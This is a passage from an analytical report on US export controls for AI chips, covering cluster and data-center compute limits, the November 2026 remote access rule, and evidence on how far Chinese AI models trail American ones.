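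These checks also burden lawful customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, said that customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He would still accept the tool if it helped get exports approved.

### Whether user controls can replace a threshold

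A user control removes the incentive to redesign chips to fall below the limits only if it also covers the redesigned chips. The headquarters rule doesn't cover them, because it doesn't apply to chips below the limits, whoever the buyer is. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, likewise applied to products in BIS's existing chip categories. Both therefore have the weaknesses of the thresholds they rely on, including that the published test doesn't limit memory bandwidth.

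A company on the Entity List needs a license for an H20 as well as an H100, so Nvidia gains nothing by making a slower chip for it. This rule is workable because the list names particular companies. If BIS applied it to every company headquartered in China, the rule would cover the chips in phones, laptops and cars, and officials would have to decide which chips to exempt.

Supporters of user controls can reply that a very rough cutoff would be enough. If every data-center chip with a TPP of at least 500 needed an operating license, a buyer trying to stay below the cutoff would need 32 chips to match one H100. Each of those chips would need its own memory and network connection, so redesign would rarely be worthwhile. The cutoff would also cover the H20. The regulator could cap each buyer's total computing by limiting the clock cycles it licensed, adjusted for the speed of the chip. The threshold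 would then only determine which chips needed the mechanism, and control would depend mainly on the regulator's decisions about users.

Such a system could also allow more trade. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better chip security could lead to more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

This is a good argument for future sales to friendly countries, where most buyers have reason to cooperate, but it is much weaker for China. Burga, who favors looser limits for more secure chips, would not offer them to China or Russia, because their governments could afford to break the protections. Huawei's chips would not need American operating licenses, and US officials could not force Chinese owners of older Nvidia chips to install new firmware. A cutoff of 500 would also cover many ordinary server processors, whose makers would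 have to add the mechanism. Until operating licenses can withstand a determined government, BIS has to decide on sales to China before the chips ship, when it can check the datasheet but not how the buyer will use the chips.

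## Limits on clusters and data centers (2022 to November 2026)

A government can also limit the combined computing power of chips that work together, regardless of each chip's speed. Such a cluster threshold addresses the aggregation objection because every added chip brings the system closer to the limit. But officials then have to decide which chips belong to one system and find out who uses them. Since 2022 the United States has set such limits for Chinese supercomputers, large American clusters and foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

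### The 2022 supercomputer definition

The October 2022 rules that introduced the first AI chip threshold also required a license to send chips, even those below the threshold, to a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. For comparison, China's Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest computer from 2016 to 2018, had a 64-bit peak of about 125 petaflops.

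The volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor filled with racks 6.5 feet high. Without a boundary like this, any group of computers on one network might count as a single machine. Volume suits a traditional supercomputer, whose processors sit close together because they exchange data constantly.

About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops, since each performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The H100 also has a fast mode that rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them and performs about 494 trillion operations per second. If that mode counts, about 400 H100s reach the 32-bit limit. The Institute for Progress calculated that a data center could hold only about 2,700 H20s. It evidently counted the fast mode, in which an H20 performs 74 trillion operations per second.

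By that method, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a peak of about 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit, and would have fitted easily into the space. DeepSeek still built the cluster, but the license requirement depended on what the exporter knew about the destination, and chip sellers often do not know how buyers will arrange the chips.

Volume is also a poor boundary for AI training, because an operator can stay below the limit by spacing out the racks. At 400 H100s per 6,400 square feet, a cluster of 10,000 would need 160,000 square feet, the size of a large data center. The longer optical fiber adds about half a microsecond of delay per 100 meters, which training can easily tolerate. The definition still had one important effect. Officials restricted the H20 in April 2025 because of the risk that it would be used in a supercomputer.

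### Reporting large clusters under the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 set a much higher line and did not limit what anyone could build. It required the owners of very large clusters to tell the federal government where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The order applied to a cluster if it met three conditions:

- All its machines were in a single data center.
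- The network between them was faster than 100 gigabits per second.
- Its theoretical peak for AI training was at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

The order also required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which a cluster of that size performs in 29 days at 40% utilization.

The order did not specify a bit length for the operations. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,500 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it takes about 7,100 of Nvidia's later B300s, which each perform 14,000 trillion operations per second. TPP largely avoids this dependence on bit length.

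Another gap was that the threshold applied only to clusters in a single data center. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would each have stayed below it at 16-bit precision, even if they trained one model together.

In September 2024 BIS proposed detailed reporting rules that would have raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and excluded the gains from sparsity. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished the rules.

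### A proposed treaty limit of 16 chips

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt development of AI more capable than humans, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would require countries to keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility under international monitoring. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put runs above 10²² under supervision.

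At 40% utilization, 16 H100s take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster at the limit could therefore run small experiments but would take years to reach the level of the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $400,000, so the limit would affect many companies and universities but almost no individuals.

If countries measured H100-equivalents by TPP, the limit would be 16 H100s or 107 H20s, so redesigned chips would not help a buyer much. The main difficulty is finding the clusters. Sixteen H100s use about 21 kilowatts, far too little for inspectors to detect from electricity use, so the treaty would depend on tracking chips from the factory onward and on China's cooperation. An export rule does not need a worldwide register or the cooperation of the buyer's government, but it can cover only chips that the exporting country controls.

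### Renting chips before November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, needed a license to receive H100s but could rent them from a Malaysian owner without one.

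ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore-based Megaspeed ran a business of this kind, supplying Chinese customers with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which the rules already prohibited. They had trouble telling the two activities apart because a company with Chinese tenants has a lawful reason to buy large numbers of chips and could later move some of them.

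Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its remote access rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the combined TPP of the chips) to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or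 Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case and calls the new control "a logical extension" of the headquarters rule.

The rule attaches the license requirement to the chips, even after they are sold, and does not treat every cloud rental as an export. If a data center later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a license, even if they had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small a share of the server's value they represent.

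Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. Under certain conditions, chips already in transit on November 19 can arrive without a new license until December 21, 2026.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. Online shops and social media companies use them to choose products or videos for each user, and BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

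The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. The requirement applies no matter how many chips the buyer wants or whom it serves. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports must be monthly. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a worse position in the US export control system.

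Finally, the rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement and the country caps that depended on it. BIS kept a few parts, including an exception for chips that companies send abroad for manufacturing. The United States thus replaced a limit on the computing power that countries could import with one on the computing power that each data center can rent to Chinese companies.

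### What 12 million TPP can train

The H100's TPP is about 15,831, so the number of H100s within the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 = 758

Together, these chips use about 1 megawatt, at 1.3 kilowatts each. The newest systems reach the same TPP with far fewer chips. Nvidia's GB300, with a TPP of about 60,000, reaches the limit at 200 chips, fewer than three 72-chip racks.

Over 90 days at 40% utilization, the 758 H100s can perform:

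758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds = 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek used 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP, to train V3. That would take about 153 days on 758 chips, so a Chinese developer could train a model like V3 at one foreign data center without triggering the license requirement. It would take the same chips almost 11 years to perform 10²⁶ operations and 53 years to match the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run of mid-2025.

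The table compares the four limits by the number of H100s that reach them.

| Limit | H100s | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer definition, 2022 | 400 to 1,500 | Chips for such a machine in China need a license |
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 50,500 to 101,000 | The owner reports the cluster |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 16 | The cluster comes under international monitoring |
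| Remote access rule, 2026 | 758 | Chips for the data center need a license |

BIS wrote that it wanted to keep these companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The limit is strict enough to keep them from training the largest models at a single site. It is less effective against smaller models that benefit from better algorithms, as V3 did. If algorithms keep improving, each year a developer will be able to train a better model with the same 758 chips.

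The limit also restricts computing capacity but not how long that capacity can be used. A developer that keeps 758 H100s busy for a year can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times as many as V3's main training run used.

### Which data centers count as linked

A company could avoid the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites, so BIS also applies it to "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition depends on how the sites work together, whereas the 2022 definition of a supercomputer depended on physical size. The newer approach suits AI better because Google and Nvidia have already trained single models across several data centers.

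The definition clearly covers three buildings that an operator connects with its own fiber to train one model. It is harder to apply to ordinary cloud providers. Large ones connect their sites around the world, copy customers' data between them and move work away from full sites. A provider with 20 sites can offer Chinese companies only 758 H100s in total if this makes the sites a unified whole, or 15,160 if each site counts separately.

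Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese companies from what they supply to everyone else. The firm says the threshold and the aggregation method are key issues for companies to raise in public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

How strict the limit is also depends on whether all Chinese customers share it. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster's account suggests a single total for each data center or linked group, so two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would together exceed it. A separate limit for each customer would be much looser, because one site could then serve ten Chinese companies with 750 H100s each.

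### Splitting work among providers

A customer can also connect sites owned by different companies. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 758 H100s from each of eight providers and combines them using a low-communication training method. At 40% utilization, the eight groups perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If splitting the run wastes a third of that, as in the research Epoch AI cites, the run still achieves the equivalent of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times V3's main run.

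BIS could argue that the developer's software makes these sites linked data centers. But each provider would see only its own customer and 758 chips, and might have no reason to suspect that the other sites exist. A provider without "knowledge," which in export law includes awareness of a high probability, may not realize that it needs a license.

Splitting a training run across sites becomes impractical for the largest models. To match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, a developer would need 214 separate sites at the limit, even if dividing the run caused no loss of efficiency. It would have to find that many willing providers, pay for the connections and keep the arrangement secret. Under the rule, a developer could therefore still use a few times V3's training compute, but a frontier run would be very hard to hide.

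Inference is much easier to split than training. The limit allows five of the 144-chip groups that DeepSeek uses to generate text, so a Chinese company could serve customers from many small, unconnected data centers and stay below the limit at each. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them abroad. This would leave China's limited domestic supply of chips for training, the hardest work to divide.

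### Chips below the threshold

Like the headquarters rule, the license requirement applies only to chips in BIS's advanced computing categories, which exclude the H20. If a Malaysian data center bought 50,000 H20s, their combined TPP would be 118 million, almost ten times the limit, but the remote access rule would not require a license for the purchase. The same is true of any other chip that Nvidia designs to fall below the thresholds.

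Leaving these chips out preserves the incentive to design them, as with the cap in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could instead count every data-center chip that a provider rents to Chinese companies. This would be less work than tracking every export because providers already know which chips they own, but it would also cover older hardware that BIS has never tried to control.

### Errors that carry over from TPP

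Summing TPP across chips also accumulates the errors in that measure. The next table shows what a Chinese tenant could get within the limit by choosing different chips. The training column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization for 90 days.

| Chip | Number within the limit | Training compute (operations) | Combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80-gigabyte version) | 2,403 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4,900 |
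| H100 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 |
| H200 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 |
| B300 | 214 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 |

The B300 does worst because BIS rates it by its 4-bit speed, which most training does not use. The A100s have nearly three times the memory bandwidth of the B300s, though they use more space and electricity. A tenant that mainly wants to generate text would therefore do better with older chips or H200s. The limit is most accurate for conventional training on chips of the H100's generation.

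These errors do not average out over many chips, because a data center usually fills a cluster with one model of chip. But they matter less under a cluster limit than under a chip threshold, where a small difference in rating can decide whether a buyer gets an unlimited number of chips or none. Under a cluster limit, an error of a third in the B300's rating changes the amount of useful computing by about a third.

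The 12 million TPP threshold will also need revision. Nvidia's 16-bit speed per chip has grown about 62% a year, and at that rate a single 72-chip rack would exceed the threshold about two years after the GB300's release in 2025. Providers would then need a license to rent even one of the newest racks to a Chinese customer.

### Observing what customers do

Chip capacity is relatively easy to check. A provider that reserves whole servers for a customer knows how many chips they contain and can find each chip's TPP on its datasheet. Officials could compare contracts with records of which machines each customer used. Shared machines are harder to check, because a customer might use 2,000 chips for an hour and none for the rest of the day. Its average use over the day would be about 83 chips, but its peak would be well above the limit.

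The customer's identity is harder to establish. ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving companies in the listed countries must identify their end users, and BIS expects them to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies to a Chinese developer that rents through a reseller in Singapore, but the developer may be much harder to find, especially if the reseller is a new company with hidden owners.

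The exemption for recommender systems also requires providers to know the purpose of the work. A social media company could rent 10,000 H100s to recommend videos and use some of them to train a language model when demand is low. Both tasks use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. A provider could ask for a written assurance, examine network traffic for signs of a large training run, or inspect the software, though the customer would probably refuse an inspection. The exemption spares a large commercial business from a control aimed at advanced models, but it is the easiest part of the rule to abuse.

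Officials have some leverage over providers that ignore misuse, because a data center that loses access to new American chips may lose most of its future business. But BIS would need the local government's help to stop anyone from using chips the data center already has.

### Early reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to keep companies from using foreign data centers to get around restrictions on shipments. The press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

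Companies reacted before the deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data-center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

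These reports suggest that the rule quickly made it harder to build data centers for Chinese tenants. They do not separate the effect of the 12 million limit from the effect of the new country license requirements, which stop shipments to a Malaysian buyer even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Companies may resume some of this business once they have licenses.

BIS suggested that some past data center arrangements with Chinese tenants may already have been illegal. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions are likely to dispute this, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data centers "significant but contestable."

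Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have meanwhile ended up in China itself, about as much power as 1,500 data centers at the rule's limit would use. As public evidence, they cite trade records in which China reports receiving 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Part of the gap is ordinary, because China lists the country where a product was made and Taiwan lists the country it ships to, and the figures include servers that need no license. But shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is typical of AI servers. The licenses for the five countries may slow this trade, but a limit on foreign data centers cannot affect chips already in China.

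The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build one there and use it from abroad, since the chips never leave the country. American officials could inspect such a site much more easily than one in Malaysia, but the rule doesn't limit how many chips the site can hold.

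## How Chinese AI models fared under the limits (2023 to 2026)

The record of Chinese AI models is a test of whether chip limits hold back capability. If they do, Chinese developers should have less computing power than American ones, use less of it to train each model, fall further behind over time and struggle to serve their users. If the limits make little difference, Chinese developers' lag should shrink regardless of the rules. By late 2026 they clearly had less computing power and smaller training runs, but their lag had neither grown steadily nor disappeared.

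### How far behind the models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI measures the Chinese lag on a given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model released by that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

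For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released in July 2025 scored 145.3, slightly above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from four months earlier but more than a point below OpenAI's o3 from April. The lag was therefore about four months. No Chinese model passed o3 in the rest of 2025, so by the end of December the lag had roughly doubled to about nine months, though one strong release can halve it.

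Every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

For 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough substitute for the gap between Chinese and American ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, while the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that in the first months of the year the best open-weight models were an average of four months and 8 ECI points behind the frontier. The lag in months is only approximate, because the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points would normally correspond to seven months.

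| Date | Measure | Gap between the best US and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | ECI | 14 months |
| July 2025 | ECI | 4 months |
| December 2025 | ECI | 9 months |
| Early 2026 | ECI, closed and open-weight models | 4 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence estimate | 6% |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points (65 and 47) |

Chinese models came close to American ones in mid-2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell to 6%, from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked behind only two American models (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state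 newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

The gap then widened. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by December 8 no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of 4 points in January. The gap grew partly because a new version of the index gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. But in just over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

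Changes in the Chinese models' lag don't closely follow the chip rules. The lag shrank from 14 months to four months between May 2024 and July 2025, although the October 2023 limits stayed in force and the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. The lag grew in autumn 2026, before the remote access rule could have affected any released model.

### Shares of computing power

The United States and China differ much more in computing power than in AI capability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

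Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. OpenAI used nearly as much at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million, while Google DeepMind used 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

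Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without export limits.

### Smaller training runs

The largest known Chinese training runs are also much smaller. The table's estimates come from Epoch AI, except those for LongCat-2.0 and Kimi K3, which come from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). The figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are speculative, and the Kimi K3 figure assumes that Moonshot trained it on 35 trillion tokens.

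| Model | Country | Date | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
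| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| LongCat-2.0 | China | By June 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | |

Training Kimi K3 took only slightly more compute than training GPT-4 had more than three years earlier, and about a twentieth as much as training Grok 4. Defenders of the limits would expect this.

The scores fit their view less well. DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute. But GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, so scores are only loosely related to training compute among American developers too.

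The compute used in a single training run also understates the advantage of having more chips. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a new model. Developers use the rest for experiments, smaller test models and later refinement. A company with ten times as many chips can try many more ideas before it commits to one.

### The chips behind the models of 2026

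Several leading Chinese developers appear to have used Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow them to import without a license. The evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A developer starts training by filling the model with random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how many processing blocks the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive in the finished model, so Unemployment Labs searched the published parameters for them and looked for the type of chip that would reproduce them.

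| Model | Developer | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Newest Qwen and GLM models tested | Alibaba, Zhipu | By November 2026 | H100, H800 or H200 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | By June 2026 | Chinese chips, according to Meituan |

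The B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, so the identification is probably sound. The method identifies the chips that created the starting numbers, and the developers very likely trained on the same chips. But it can't show where the chips were. A Chinese company could have rented them abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026.

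Unemployment Labs estimates that Moonshot needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months to train Kimi K3. Measured by 8-bit speed, 3,000 GB300s equal about 7,000 H100s, or 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. Export controls can therefore keep China's total computing power low and still fail to prevent a particular training run. A cluster of 2,000 to 3,000 chips would be 10 to 15 times the size that the remote access rule now allows without a license.

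Chinese chips have a larger role after the main training run. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek used them for part of the training but did not establish which part. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a Huawei-led team later refined the model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. But Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, judges that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at inference and are struggling with training.

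Meituan, a delivery company, is the main exception. It reported training LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model. Cunningham infers from Meituan's description of the memory that the chips were similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. This is good evidence that a Chinese company can complete a large training run without American chips, but even with such a large cluster, LongCat-2.0 performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

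Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days.

### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions at a private meeting, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that a firm that had invested in DeepSeek verified it. *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (虎嗅网, 2026) warns that speech recognition software produced the text, so some numbers may be wrong.

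Liang attributed the whole gap with the United States, including differences in talent, to computing power. Liang said the world's largest model used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese models used tens of billions. Training a model that large would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. DeepSeek could not have afforded it even by spending 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion). Liang said the company did not know how much more models would improve as they grew, because it lacked the chips to find out.

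凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) quotes Liang Wenfeng as saying that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States. That many chips would provide about 1% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Liang's estimate of the lag is longer than most estimates based on benchmarks.

These remarks strongly support the view that limits on computing power matter, because Liang heads a company often cited as proof that they don't. But he was raising money, so he had a reason to stress what more chips would make possible.

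There is less evidence that Chinese companies cannot serve their users. Liang expected demand, rather than computing power, to limit DeepSeek's sales to businesses. DeepSeek had reportedly received about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that the chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day running mostly the smaller V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion running V4-Pro. DeepSeek's business customers needed roughly 3 to 10 trillion, so the chips are adequate for the smaller model but might not be for the larger one.

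Chinese models can still cost more to serve. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, compared with $1.01 for OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol. Less efficient chips may explain some of the difference, but so may longer answers or higher profit margins.

### Other explanations for the short lag

Chips that companies bought before BIS restricted them explain much of the Chinese models' record through 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and Moonshot disclosed that it had used the same chip for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, more than two years after BIS restricted the H800. Allowing H800 sales was a flaw in the October 2022 threshold, but any export control would have a delayed effect, because none removes chips that buyers already have.

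Chinese companies can get around chip thresholds and national import caps by renting chips that stay outside China. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance. The remote access rule of November 2026 directly addresses such arrangements.

Smuggling weakens nearly every export control, including caps and better measures of chip performance. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling through 2025 totaled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips. Smuggling is a failure of enforcement, but it is also some evidence that the thresholds cover the right chips, because buyers would have little reason to take the risk if the chips they could legally import were as useful.

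Chinese-made chips were too scarce by 2026 to explain much of the performance of Chinese AI models. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Chip thresholds do not restrict Huawei's production, although other US controls do.

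Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing power. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 11 ECI points higher than GPT-4 had two years earlier, with about a sixth of the training compute. American developers can use these methods, as well as the techniques behind Hunyuan-Large, on more chips.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of doing this on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that this greatly shortened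 development and reduced its cost. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice worldwide (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the 35 trillion that Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. But a model can learn far more per token from a stronger model's worked solutions than from ordinary text, so the quantity alone doesn't show how much distillation helped. To the extent that distillation helps, it weakens every control on computing power, because the developer gains capability that someone else's chips produced. Because it requires a better model to learn from, distillation can help explain why Chinese models stay only a few months behind, but it could hardly put them ahead.

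A crackdown on distillation may also have contributed to the wider gap in late 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists both the crackdown and export controls as reasons Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

### How defenders and critics interpret the record

| Evidence | Defenders of the limits | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| China has about a tenth of the computing power | The controls keep the total low | Chinese companies also have less money |
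| Chinese models lag by several months | The United States has kept its lead | The lag is short and has not grown steadily |
| Leading models match Blackwell chips | Developers still want the restricted chips | The controls do not keep those chips from them |
| Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips | It took 50,000 chips and fell short of the frontier | China can train large models without American chips |

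McGuire expects China's chip shortage to become more acute because demand for computing power is growing exponentially. If so, the short lag of 2025 and mid-2026 was temporary, and the wider gap at the end of 2026 is an early sign of what will follow. American developers may also be using their extra computing power to speed up research. 虎嗅网 cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of the company's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in 2026.

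Cunningham concludes that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models and clusters rather than whether they can build them. LongCat-2.0 and Kimi K3 fit this conclusion, since both use only a small part of the model for each token. Neither model is evidence that the extra cost is unimportant.

The data cannot show how large the lag would have been without the limits. The ECI record starts in January 2023, three months after the first threshold, so it has no data from before the limits. BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment and memory during these years, and models often appear a year or more after their developers bought the chips. Even a clear increase in the lag could result from an earlier rule, a shortage of Chinese chips, less distillation or faster progress in the United States.

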